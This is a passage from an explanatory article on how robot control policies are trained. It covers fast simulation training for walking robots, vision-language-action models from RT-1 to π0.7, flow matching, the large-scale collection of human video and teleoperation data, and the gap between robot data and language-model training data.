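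Bohlinger and Peters set the fastest time, in November 2026. Their system trains a small world model, a network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The policy then practices inside this network, which runs about 65 times faster than the physics simulator. Because the world model is a neural network, the system can calculate exactly how a small change in the policy would change the predicted reward, which PPO has to estimate from random trials. As a result, the system needed an eighth as much simulated experience as the algorithm from the 15-minute result. On one H100, a newer data-center chip, it reached the target in 2.5 minutes, compared with about 9.5 for that algorithm. On four H100s, it took 46 seconds.

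| Robot and task | Hardware | Training time | Ran on a real robot | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANYmal, following speed commands | one desktop graphics chip | 4 hours | yes | Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019 |
| ANYmal, flat ground | one RTX A6000 | under 4 minutes | not reported | Rudin and colleagues, 2021 |
| ANYmal, stairs, slopes and obstacles | one RTX A6000 | under 20 minutes | yes | Rudin and colleagues, 2021 |
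| G1 and T1, slightly rough ground | one RTX 4090 | 15 minutes | yes | Seo and colleagues, 2025 |
| G1, flat ground | one RTX 5090 | about 20 minutes | yes | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |
| G1, stairs without cameras | one RTX 5090 | about 4 hours | yes | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |
| G1, slightly rough ground | one H100 | 2.5 minutes | no | Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 |
| G1, slightly rough ground | four H100s | 46 seconds | no | Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 |

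The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the chips differ and each team chose its own standard for a finished policy. The times from Bohlinger and Peters also leave out starting the program and compiling its code, which takes 20 seconds to three minutes and can now exceed the training time.

Training a humanoid to copy recorded human movements has sped up in the same way. *∇Mimic* (2026) reports that a policy trained for 1.5 minutes on one chip copied 40 recordings as well as one trained with PPO for five hours. *BlinkMimic* (2026) reports reaching a stricter standard on the same recordings in 3.38 minutes, including startup.

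The time saved matters mostly because developers have to train a policy many times. They test it on the robot, see what goes wrong, change the simulator or the reward, and train again. In an eight-hour day, they can fit in two four-hour runs or 32 runs of 15 minutes. The same method also worked on other robots. Rudin and colleagues retrained an older ANYmal, and one carrying an arm, without changing the rewards. The two-legged robot Cassie needed only one extra reward, for standing on a single foot. Simulation became the standard way to train walking because almost any robotics team could now afford to train policies this way on a single computer.

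### Longer practice and better simulators

Some developers have used the extra speed to give robots far more practice. According to Understanding AI, Skild trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the policy could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

In September 2026, Skild announced that a G1 humanoid had learned soccer with its robot foundation model, S1. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes two stages of training. The robot first practiced drills, such as dribbling in different directions and kicking, each with its own reward and a human movement to follow. It then played more than 140 simulated years of matches against recent versions of itself, with a reward for scoring goals. It learned to dodge defenders, shield the ball and tackle without separate rewards for those skills. Skild reports that the robot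 can play against people and other robots in the real world, but has not yet explained how it moved the policy out of the simulator.

Skild didn't disclose the computing time either. At 2,000 times real time, one chip would need about 26 days to simulate 140 years, so a few dozen chips could finish in a day. A soccer simulation probably runs more slowly, because it involves several robots, a ball and a larger model.

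Skild used NVIDIA's simulation software. Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, can also render realistic camera images and can now use Newton, a physics engine NVIDIA developed with Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, writes for NVIDIA that Newton lets the software simulate cables, cloth and complicated robot hands. On one benchmark where a robot hand uses vision to handle objects, Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 with the older engine.

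### Why handling objects did not speed up as much

Simulating contact takes a lot of computing. Rudin and colleagues saved time by computing contact only for ANYmal's feet, lower legs, knees and body, and the simulation ran about twice as fast once the robots had stopped falling over. A hand can't avoid contact this way, because its fingers have to keep touching the object.

Simulating cameras takes even more computation. A robot can walk blind or with a rough height map, but a robot that handles objects usually has to see them. Mittal and colleagues found that drawing the images typically takes most of the simulation time in such tasks. With their most realistic camera, a single chip ran out of memory beyond 48 copies of the robot. A simpler way of drawing images can handle thousands, and their benchmark for a robot hand used images of only 64 by 64 pixels.

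Even so, the simulator's speed is probably not the main problem. Isaac Lab simulated a robot hand grasping and lifting objects, without cameras, at more than 900,000 steps a second on eight chips. But if the simulated friction is wrong, the policy learns the wrong grip however fast the simulator runs. These skills also take longer to learn. Training a robot hand to move an object to a chosen position and orientation took about 16 hours in Isaac Lab, with eight training runs in parallel on one or two chips each.

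The other obstacle is that each handling task needs its own reward. Even at one working day per task, an engineer would need about four years to write rewards for 1,000 household tasks. Isaac Lab 3.0 lets developers use AI agents to set up training environments, which could reduce that time.

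## 2022 to 2024: one model trained on demonstrations from many robots

Learning from demonstrations requires neither a reward nor an accurate simulator. But until about 2022, researchers mostly recorded demonstrations for one task at a time and trained a separate policy on each set. To train one policy on many tasks, roboticists adopted the training method of language models and their network, the transformer, which processes a sequence of tokens and lets each token draw information from the others. Images, instructions and motions can all be converted to tokens, so one transformer can handle all three.

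### RT-1: one network, 700 instructions

Google spent 17 months collecting demonstrations for *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) with 13 robots, each with one arm on a wheeled base. People demonstrated tasks such as picking up a can or opening a drawer, mostly in a mock office kitchen. They recorded about 130,000 demonstrations covering more than 700 instructions.

RT-1 was a transformer with 35 million parameters, far fewer than most language models have. It received the last six camera images and the instruction and output 11 numbers: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the base, and one to switch between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. The researchers rounded each number to one of 256 levels, so the network could predict a level the way a language model predicts its next token. RT-1 issued three commands a second. The team allowed less than a tenth of a second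 for each computation, so a larger model would have been too slow.

RT-1 succeeded 97 percent of the time on instructions from its training data. Tests run for the next model showed that RT-1 did much worse outside that data.

### RT-2: writing motions as text

A few kitchens contain only a small part of what people might ask a robot to pick up. The web covers far more, and vision-language models had already learned from it. These models take images and text as input and produce text, such as an answer to a question about a picture. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained two of them to control a robot and called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA).

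The model wrote each motion as a string of eight numbers. When asked for a drink, one version first wrote a plan to pick up a can of 7up, then output "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127". The first number controls whether the robot stops, the next three move the gripper, three more rotate it, and the last one opens or closes it. The team trained the model on RT-1's demonstrations and kept mixing in web data so that it would not lose what it had already learned.

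The table shows success rates on the same type of robot. The third row covers instructions that depend on knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift or moving a banana near the sum of two plus one.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, 12 billion parameters | RT-2, 55 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions from the training data | 92% | 93% | 91% |
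| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Instructions that need outside knowledge | 17% | 40% | 60% |

All three models had the same robot data, so web pretraining is the likely reason for the gains, though the RT-2 models were also much larger. In a further test that held size constant, a five-billion-parameter version of RT-2 succeeded on 9 percent of the unfamiliar cases when it started from random parameters and 42 percent when it started from the pretrained model.

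Pretraining did not teach the robot any new motions. Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding one. In a separate setup where a robot pushed objects around a table, RT-2 chose the right object but let a pen roll off the edge. A model can learn from web pages what a strawberry looks like and which bowl it belongs in, but very little about how hard to squeeze it.

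RT-2 was also slow. Its largest version ran on Google's servers and sent the robot one to three commands a second over the network.

### Pooling the world's robot data

Other laboratories had demonstrations too, but each had its own robots, cameras and file formats. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, containing more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. They kept one camera view per dataset and converted the actions to seven numbers for the position, rotation and opening of the gripper. They did not align the coordinate systems, so two robots given the same seven numbers could move quite differently.

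To test whether one robot could learn from another's data under these conditions, the team retrained RT-2 on data from nine kinds of robot arm and called the result RT-2-X. They then tested Google's robot on skills that were missing from its own data but present in Bridge, a collection recorded with a different arm, the WidowX.

| Training data | Success on skills from the WidowX data | Success with unfamiliar objects and settings |
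| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's robot only (RT-2) | 27.3% | 62% |
| Nine kinds of robot (RT-2-X) | 75.8% | 61% |
| The same, without Bridge | 42.8% | 54% |

Leaving out the Bridge data removed about two thirds of the improvement, so the skills seem to have come from the other robot. The pooled data made no difference on unfamiliar objects, where RT-2 could already rely on knowledge from the web. The test was also fairly easy, because both robots were single arms whose actions could be described by the same seven numbers. O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots with very different bodies, or a robot absent from the training data.

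Network size also mattered. When the team trained the small RT-1 network on the pooled data, its success rate on Google's own tasks fell from 92 to 73 percent, while the 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X reached 91 percent. The small network still helped laboratories with little data, beating their own methods on four of five small datasets.

Most of the pooled data came from a few rooms per laboratory. *DROID* (2024) describes a year-long effort to collect more varied data across 564 scenes in 52 buildings. The effort produced 76,000 demonstrations but only 350 hours of data, or about 17 seconds per demonstration.

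Two open models followed in 2024. Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024), in *Octo*, trained a network of 93 million parameters on 800,000 of the pooled recordings. They intended it as a starting point for other laboratories to fine-tune, which means post-training it on a small set of demonstrations of their own task or robot. OpenVLA had seven billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 recordings, using 64 A100 chips for 14 days. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that the model beat RT-2-X by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks with about an eighth of the parameters. Its developers also tried adding DROID, but the model predicted DROID's actions badly throughout training, so they dropped it for the final third. They suspected that the data was too varied for a model of that size, or that it needed a bigger share of the training.

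OpenVLA became the basis for much later research, as *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes, because anyone could download and modify it.

### Inside a VLA

OpenVLA has three parts. A network called an image encoder divides the camera image into 256 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers describing what is there. A small network converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, then receives the converted patches followed by the instruction and predicts what comes next.

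The developers had the model predict actions as tokens. They divided the usual range of each of the seven numbers in an action into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin one of the 256 tokens that Llama used least. For example, if the gripper can move up to 5 centimeters either way in one step, each bin covers 10/256 of a centimeter, or about 0.4 millimeters. With the bins numbered from 0, a move of 1.2 centimeters falls in bin 158. The model then learns to predict these tokens in the same way it learns to predict text.

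This method let the developers reuse the software written for language models, but it is slow because the model writes one token at a time. OpenVLA produced about six actions, or 42 tokens, a second on a gaming chip. A robot with two arms needs 14 numbers per command, so smooth motion at 50 commands a second takes 700 tokens a second. OpenVLA would need about 17 seconds to write that many.

### From noise to motion

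A model can instead produce the whole motion at once, as ordinary decimal numbers. Octo did this with diffusion, the method image generators use to turn random noise into a picture over several steps. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), Physical Intelligence's first robot foundation model, used a closely related method called flow matching.

For each training example, the computer takes a demonstrated block of actions $A$, some random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and a random number $\tau$ between 0 and 1. It mixes them into

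$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon,$$

which is pure noise at $\tau=0$ and the demonstration at $\tau=1$. The network $v_\theta$ receives this mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the robot's observation $o$. It learns to output the direction from the noise to the demonstration, and the loss is its average squared error:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)-(A-\epsilon)\,\big\|^2 .$$

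(The paper prints the target as $\epsilon-A$, but its rule for generating actions only works with $A-\epsilon$.) To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of size $\delta=0.1$:

$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^{\tau}+\delta\,v_\theta(A^{\tau},o).$$

One number can describe the motion of the robot that has to reach past a bottle, with 1 for passing on the right, −1 for passing on the left, and 0 for hitting the bottle. Half of the demonstrators went right and half went left. In one training example, the demonstrator went right, so $A=1$. If the noise is −0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.25, the mixture is $0.25\times1+0.75\times(-0.6)=-0.2$, and the correct output is $1-(-0.6)=1.6$. A network that outputs 1.1 has a squared error of 0.25.

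A demonstration on the left can produce the same mixture of −0.2, with a correct output of about −1.07. The network can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns an average, weighted by how likely each is. The mixture contains less noise as $\tau$ grows, and the side becomes clear. Suppose a perfectly trained policy starts from a noise value of 0.5:

| $\tau$ | Action so far | Network's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
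| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.00 | |

The action first drifts toward the middle, then moves right and ends at 1. If the noise had been −0.5, it would have ended at −1. A network trained with the same squared error to give a single best guess would have output the average, 0.

The policy does this for many numbers at once. Like π0.7, π0 generates a block of 50 commands, each with up to 18 numbers for the arms, grippers, base and torso.

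### Action chunks, and a small model beside a large one

Roboticists call such a block an action chunk. Chunks give a large model time to run. With three cameras and a gaming chip, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk, including 14 to encode the images, 32 for the vision-language model to process them, and 27 for the ten flow-matching steps. If it produced one command at a time, the robot would get at most about 14 commands a second. Instead, the faster robots carry out 25 commands, or half a second of motion, before switching to a new chunk. But a robot can't react to a surprise until the next chunk arrives.

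The ten steps are quick because a much smaller network performs them. π0 combines a vision-language model of three billion parameters with an "action expert" of 300 million. The large model runs once per chunk, and its intermediate results are stored for the action expert to use at each of the ten steps. Running the large model ten times would take about 320 milliseconds.

OpenVLA soon changed in a similar way. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a modified version that outputs continuous actions instead of tokens and produces them in chunks. By mid-2026 most VLAs used vision-language models of two to four billion parameters, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), so the trend toward very large robot models that RT-2 seemed to begin did not continue.

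| Model | Year | Parameters | Robot data | How it produces actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-1 | 2022 | 35 million | 130,000 demonstrations, one kind of robot | tokens |
| RT-2 | 2023 | up to 55 billion | RT-1's data | tokens |
| Octo | 2024 | 93 million | 800,000 pooled recordings | diffusion |
| OpenVLA | 2024 | 7 billion | 970,000 pooled recordings | tokens |
| π0 | 2024 | 3.3 billion | about 10,000 hours, plus open datasets | flow matching |

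Action tokens are still used in training. Ai and colleagues train the large part of π0.7 to predict them, because this training is more stable, and use flow matching only in the action expert.

### Pretrained robots still needed fine-tuning

Researchers hoped all these models would let robots follow new instructions as readily as language models answer new questions, but the robots mostly didn't.

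π0 came closer than its predecessors. Black and colleagues pretrained it on seven kinds of robot setup and 68 broadly defined tasks. With no further training, it folded a flattened T-shirt and cleared an easy table almost perfectly. Harder work took fine-tuning, with about 5 hours of demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the most complex. One of the hard tasks was to take crumpled clothes out of a bin, fold them and stack them. After fine-tuning, π0 earned more than half of the available points on every complex task, in ten trials each.

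When fine-tuned on new tasks, OpenVLA and Octo both did worse than small policies trained from scratch on each task alone, so pretraining on the pooled data had not yet helped there. π0's pretraining did help, sometimes doubling the score that the same network reached without it. But some of π0's lead came from the way it produces actions. A smaller version without a pretrained vision-language model also beat OpenVLA and Octo on familiar tasks when all three trained on the same robot data.

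A later test by ETHRC, a student robotics club at ETH Zurich, shows how large the gap can be. ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6* compares two versions of a three-billion-parameter robot model from NVIDIA in a simulation of Google's robot. The general version failed all 20 attempts to pick up a Coke can, while a version fine-tuned on real demonstrations from that type of robot succeeded in all 20. Both versions ran in the same simulator, so the simulator can't explain the difference.

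The fine-tuned model was narrow too. It closed a drawer in 8 of 20 attempts and failed to open one in all 10 attempts. When the students told it not to pick up the can, it still picked it up in 7 of 10 attempts. It did nothing useful without an instruction, so it depended on the text. But it apparently didn't distinguish "pick" from "don't pick". The samples are small, and NVIDIA's own 200-attempt tests gave higher scores for drawers.

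### π0.5 and π0.7: more kinds of data

Physical Intelligence next tried to make fine-tuning unnecessary by broadening the training data. Its *π0.5* (2025) describes a model meant to work in homes that were not in its training data. The team had only about 400 hours of data from the wheeled robots they wanted to use, so they added data from stationary robots in many homes, older data from other robots, and web images and text. They then tested the effect of removing one source at a time.

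| Training data | Success at cleaning tasks | Success at putting unfamiliar objects in a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without the older data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The web data helped only with unfamiliar objects, as it had for RT-2. Data from other robots helped on both tests and mattered more, even on a type of robot that had its own data. All four versions started from a vision-language model pretrained on the web, so the table understates what the web contributed. When trained on data from about 100 environments, the model performed nearly as well in a new place as one trained on data from that place. π0.5 could tidy a bedroom or put dishes in the sink in a new home, but its developers did not aim for new skills, and it still made frequent mistakes.

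Demonstrations vary in speed and skill, and a model trained on all of them tends to produce a mediocre average. In π0.7, released in April 2026, Ai and colleagues addressed this by labeling each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. The model learns what behavior each label describes, including from recordings of failures. At run time, the developers can ask it to peel vegetables in 8,000 control steps (160 seconds), at quality 5 and without mistakes. A version trained without these labels did worse on every task they compared.

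A prompt can also contain a picture of the goal. For "open the fridge door", an image of the gripper on the handle shows how to hold it, which the words don't specify. A separate model, adapted from an image generator, creates these pictures from the current camera view and the instruction, and makes new ones at least every four seconds. The pictures improved π0.7's performance on unusual instructions, such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate. Other developers have built models that predict future video and actions together.

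Without task-specific training, π0.7 matched specialist policies that Physical Intelligence had tuned for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, some of them through practice on real robots. But its training data included recordings of those specialists at work, so the company had already done the tuning once. The harder test was folding laundry on a different robot, a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the team had recorded no folding. π0.7 succeeded as often as experienced operators steering that robot through the task for the first time, according to Ai and colleagues. The model had, however, trained on other tasks using the same arms.

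The team also instructed π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had no demonstrations of. With only that instruction, the robot got partway after several false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The team then used the spoken steps to fine-tune a second policy that generates these instructions, and the robot could do the task without a coach. The team searched the training data for the source of the skill and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from DROID.

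## 2024 to 2026: from thousands to hundreds of thousands of hours of data

π0.7's training data happened to include two air-fryer recordings, but developers can't count on such luck for every job in a kitchen or workshop, so they set out to record far more of people doing manual work. In 2024, the roughly 10,000 hours of data used to train π0 was a large collection. By late 2026, three companies had each reported about a million hours, nearly all of it footage of people working without a robot.

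### Ways to record an action

Teleoperation produces the data that fits a robot best, because the robot can make every motion in the recording. Its cost depends heavily on how much of each hour is usable:

$$\text{cost per usable hour}=\frac{\text{hourly cost of operator and robot}}{\text{share of the time that yields usable data}}$$

If an operator costs $20 an hour, a robot costs $10 an hour over its working life, and a third of the time yields usable data, each usable hour costs $90 before labeling. These prices are illustrative, but doubling the data takes about twice as many robots and operators. Some companies are still willing to pay for it. Potter describes factories full of people whose only job is to steer robots through tasks, and a reporter for Understanding AI watched men in China wearing virtual-reality headsets make humanoids open fridges and sweep up trash.

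A person can record a task without a robot by doing it with a handheld gripper that is like the robot's and has a camera attached. Software works out the gripper's path from the video, and a separate measurement gives the distance between its fingers. Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced a well-known design, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), in 2024. If the robot carries the same gripper and camera, its view looks much like the training data. The person also feels the object through the handle. But the recording contains nothing about an arm, so the person may twist the gripper into positions that the robot can't reach. Two fingers also can't do everything a hand does.

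Gloves and exoskeletons (rigid frames worn over the hand or arm) record whole hands. Some force the wearer to move the way a robot would, according to Understanding AI. *World In Your Hands* (2025) instead uses a light kit that leaves movement free. It reports over 1,000 hours of data from factories, supermarkets, hotels and restaurants, with motion accurate to within centimeters, which is coarse for a delicate grip. Every worker also needs a set of the equipment.

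Egocentric video needs only a camera on the worker's head. In May 2026, the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free because it planned to sell robotics companies the footage from cameras under the brims of its cleaners' caps. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) relays an estimate, which an unnamed industry expert gave the newsletter ChinaTalk, that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. The total is roughly $100, so a finished hour of video may not be much cheaper than an hour of teleoperation. But video is easier to collect in large amounts because cameras are cheap, millions of people already do the work being filmed, and software could take over more of the preparation.

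The people in these videos include factory workers and gig workers. *Egocentric-100K*, an open dataset from the company Build AI, contains 100,405 hours of video from 14,228 workers, an average of about seven hours each. They wore camera glasses on production lines in Southeast Asia, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*. Shao (2026) reports in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* that Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, has launched a platform where gig workers film themselves doing physical work, and that its customers include three frontier AI labs. If the 100 yuan in the Chinese estimate includes the worker's pay, that pay is at most about $14 per hour of video.

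Robots can also collect data by recording their own attempts at tasks. These recordings come from the robot's own body and cameras and include the exact commands, and collecting them takes little labor, as Google's room of robot arms showed. But a robot can only record what it can already attempt, so the chicken-and-egg problem that Pathak described limits this source for now.

According to a summary by the software company Daft, Jim Fan, who works on robots at NVIDIA, ranks teleoperation last among these methods in how far it can scale, and expects it to shrink to a negligible share within a year or two. He thinks wearable devices can produce hundreds of thousands of hours of data, and egocentric video 10 million hours within a year.

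### From a hand on video to a robot's joints

Footage of human hands contains no robot commands, so software has to create them. *EgoScale* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and two universities, did this for 20,854 hours of video. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes the steps.

Software first has to locate the hands. Some devices track them during recording. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset to record 829 hours of video together with the 3D positions of hands and fingers. Ordinary video has no such data, so a neural network has to estimate the positions from the images. EgoScale describes each hand by 21 points, usually the wrist and four points along each finger. The software also needs the camera's motion, because a still hand shifts in the picture whenever the wearer turns their head.

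The next step is retargeting, which maps the person's hand to the robot's joints. Copying the angles directly would put the fingertips in the wrong places, because the two hands differ in size and shape. A common method looks for the joint angles that bring the robot's hand closest to the person's in each frame:

$$q_t=\arg\min_{q}\ \sum_i \big\|\,s\,h_{i,t}-f_i(q)\,\big\|^2+\lambda\,\|q-q_{t-1}\|^2$$

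Here $h_{i,t}$ is the position of point $i$ on the person's hand relative to the wrist in frame $t$, $s$ corrects for hand size, and $f_i(q)$ is the position of the matching point on the robot's hand when its joints are at angles $q$. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, discourages jumps between frames. The policy then learns to predict these angles, as if someone had teleoperated the robot. EgoScale used a robot hand with 22 independent joint motions, built much like a human one. Training on all the joint angles worked better than training only on wrist or fingertip motion.

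Retargeting a whole humanoid body is harder, because a cheap head camera doesn't record how the person's torso moved. *IronMind* (2026), from the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG, describes hand motion relative to the camera, so the torso's motion isn't needed. It also weights each frame by quality, because hand tracking is noisy.

Filtering can remove a lot of data. *HuGe* (2026) describes training a Unitree G1 humanoid partly on EgoVerse, a shared dataset of more than 1,300 hours. The developers checked the tracking, the camera calibration, the length of each segment and whether the G1 could make the motions, and kept 47 hours. (They may not have started with the whole dataset.)

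The last step is a small set of recordings that connects the human video to the robot, because a robot's hands look different on camera from a person's and many robots also have cameras on their wrists. For EgoScale, people recorded about 50 hours wearing gloves, wrist trackers and wrist cameras arranged as on the robot, and the team added about 4 hours of robot data. They trained the policy first on the large set of human video, then on this aligned set, then on the task. Pretraining on human video raised the average success rate by 54 percent compared with no pretraining, and it also helped a Unitree hand with only three fingers. As EconoTimes points out, the gain still depended on the robot data and the later training.

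*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) follows similar steps with a world action model, which predicts future video and robot actions together. The developers pretrained it on 50,000 hours of head-camera video, then continued training on human recordings that also include video from two wrist cameras.

### The missing forces

O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, objects that human video does not record joint torques (turning forces) or touch. On video, a hand resting on a table can look the same as a hand pressing hard on it.

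This matters even for robots whose policies output positions, because many of these robots turn positions into forces. The robot's controller often behaves like a spring between where a finger is and where the policy wants it to be:

$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}}-x_{\text{actual}})$$

Suppose the stiffness $k$ is 1,000 newtons per meter and a teleoperator presses on a table by setting the finger's target 1 centimeter below the surface. The finger stops at the surface and pushes with 10 newtons. The recording stores the target, so a policy that copies it will also press. A video shows only that the fingertip stops at the surface, so the software sets the target there, and a robot that copies it touches the table with no force.

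Proponents of human video usually reply that it only has to teach the broad motion, such as what to reach for and how to shape the hand, and that a few hours of robot data can teach the forces. EgoScale's results support this for the tasks it covered. Many teleoperated datasets also lack touch readings, and π0.7 uses only cameras and joint angles. Gloves with pressure sensors could supply some of the missing force data but would require more equipment. Tasks such as tightening a lid, where force matters more than visible motion, will probably require more robot data.

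### A hundredfold growth, mostly in video of people

Almost all the growth in training data since 2024 has been in recordings of people. Understanding AI calls ABC-130K the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, but it has a third as many hours as Physical Intelligence held privately in 2024. Build AI's open collection of human video grew from 10,000 hours in November 2025 to about a million in April 2026, according to Labellerr.

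| Collection | Date | Hours | Recordings of | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROID | 2024 | 350 | robots | open |
| π0 | 2024 | about 10,000 | robots | private |
| ABC-130K | 2026 | 3,500 | robots | open |
| Generalist | November 2025 | 270,000 | real-world object handling | private |
| Generalist | April 2026 | 500,000 | real-world object handling | private |
| EgoDex | May 2025 | 829 | people, with hand tracking | open |
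| Egocentric-100K | December 2025 | 100,405 | people | open |
| Egocentric-1M | April 2026 | about 1 million | people | open |
| DYNA-2 | August 2026 | over 1 million | people | private |
| Human-1M | November 2026 | 1 million | people, with head and hand tracking | 100,000 hours open |

Generalist is a startup that builds robot foundation models. Dyna Robotics pretrained its DYNA-2 model without robot actions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *全球首个！10万小时人类数据全开源，Hugging Face罕见站台* (2026). NVIDIA's Human-1M pairs video with text descriptions, and O'Shei notes that NVIDIA is keeping 900,000 of the million hours private.

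These totals don't all count the same thing. *Gravis* (2026) reports about 370,000 hours for training a world action model, of which 267,000 are egocentric video and the rest come from robots and UMI grippers. That total includes parts of the recordings that the developers later removed because they had no valid actions. Companies can also announce more data than they have released. 凤凰网 reported in August 2026 that the company Lightwheel was opening 100,000 hours of human data, but Stephens, in *EgoSuite-Open100K*, describes a first release of 10,000 hours.

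Developers still mix in other kinds of data. NVIDIA pretrained its open robot model GR00T 1.7 on about 32,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 8,000 hours from simulation.

### How far behind text?

Comparing these hours with the text behind language models requires a way to convert tokens into time. The simplest is to ask how long a person would need to read the text. Assume that a token is three quarters of a word, that the person reads 240 words a minute, and that they never stop. Then $N$ tokens take

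$$H=\frac{0.75\,N}{240\times 60}\ \text{hours}.$$

Training a large language model takes about 15 trillion tokens, for which $H$ is 781 million hours, or 89,000 years. Goldberg's "100,000-year data gap" is this kind of figure. A million hours of recordings is only 114 years.

But reading speed has little to do with how much a robot learns in an hour. Another approach is to count the tokens in the robot's motion. The motion of the two-armed robot that OpenVLA was too slow to control comes to 700 tokens a second, but most contain nothing new because each command is almost the same as the one before. FAST, a method for compressing robot motion, needs about 42 tokens for a block of 16 commands in one large dataset, or about 26 tokens a second at ten commands a second.

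| Conversion | Tokens per hour | Hours to match GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | Hours to match 15 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading speed | 19,200 | 16 million | 781 million |
| Compressed motion | 94,500 | 3.2 million | 159 million |
| Every command | 2.5 million | 119,000 | 6 million |

A million hours could be anywhere from a sixth to less than a seven-hundredth of the data for a modern language model. The compressed count seems the most reasonable of the three measures, although it leaves out everything in the images. By that count, a million hours is about 1/160 of the data for a language model, and another 159 million hours would cost some $16 billion at about $100 per finished hour. If Fan is right about 10 million hours within a year, the fraction would rise to about 1/16.

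The count also assumes that an hour of robot data is as varied as the text it replaces. An assembly-line worker may repeat one motion all day, so seven hours of footage from one worker probably teaches a robot less than seven hours spread across seven homes.

Goldberg argues that ordinary engineering can close the gap by making robots useful enough to deploy, so that they can collect data as they work. Others would close it with simulation. Some of what robots need to know may already be in text and pictures, as the results for RT-2 and π0.5 suggested.

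### Which data helped

Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute tested this in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) by adding different kinds of data, one at a time. They started with 523 hours of demonstrations on their own robots, 45 of them simulated. The additional data available was 1,150 hours from 12 other robot setups, 2,271 hours of human video, 50 million examples of images with text, and written descriptions of what the robots or people were doing. They trained 89 policies, all VLAs built on the same three-billion-parameter vision-language model, and ran 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones.

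The additions mattered for new tasks, changes in lighting, camera position or background, and following instructions, but none made a significant difference on tasks already in the robots' own data.

| Added data | Effect in those harder tests |
| --- | --- |
| Images with text | among the largest gains |
| Descriptions of human video | among the largest gains |
| Descriptions of the robots' own motions | gains, larger when an AI model wrote them than when a script did |
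| Demonstrations from other robots | gains, mainly when used only in the first phase of training |
| Motion codes inferred from human video | gains only with little robot data |
| The robots' own actions as tokens | no reliable gain, and FAST tokens hurt on new tasks |

The timing of the data mattered because training had two phases, a broad one and then one on the target robot. Demonstrations from other robots gave the policy general skills in the first phase, but in the second it had to specialize in the target robot. Images with text helped in both phases, probably because they kept the model from forgetting what it knew about objects missing from the robot data.

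The result for action tokens seems to conflict with π0.7's use of them in training. Lin and colleagues suggest that the tokens may help when there is much more robot data, and in their tests FAST did better when they included other robots' demonstrations.

Trained on all the helpful data combined, the policy succeeded in 72.6 percent of simulated trials on new tasks, a reported 36.4 percent improvement over training on data from the researchers' own robots alone. On a real two-armed robot, it completed 69.4 percent of the work in instruction-following tests, a 45.3 percent improvement. After training on 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, such as packing items into a string bag, it completed 90.2 percent of the work. A policy pretrained only on data from the researchers' own robots often failed at the precise parts, such as putting a cap on a bottle. Text and pictures therefore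 seem to help with more than recognizing objects, although the combined policy had also seen other robots' demonstrations.

Human video helped these policies mainly through the written descriptions. The motion codes came from a network that compresses the change between video frames without data on the hand's position. When Lin and colleagues added a training phase on these codes to a policy that already had all the robot data, the policy did not improve. EgoScale got better results from human motion, but it tracked the fingers, used about nine times as much video, and controlled robot hands with fingers. Lin and colleagues did not try tracked hand motion, but they call it a promising next step.

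## 2024 to 2026: whether robot models obey scaling laws

The Toyota team compared kinds of data, but a company deciding whether to record another million hours also needs to know how much the extra data would improve its robots. Developers of language models can estimate such gains from a scaling law before they pay for a training run. Since 2024 several teams have looked for a similar law for robots, and most report finding one.

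### What an exponent means

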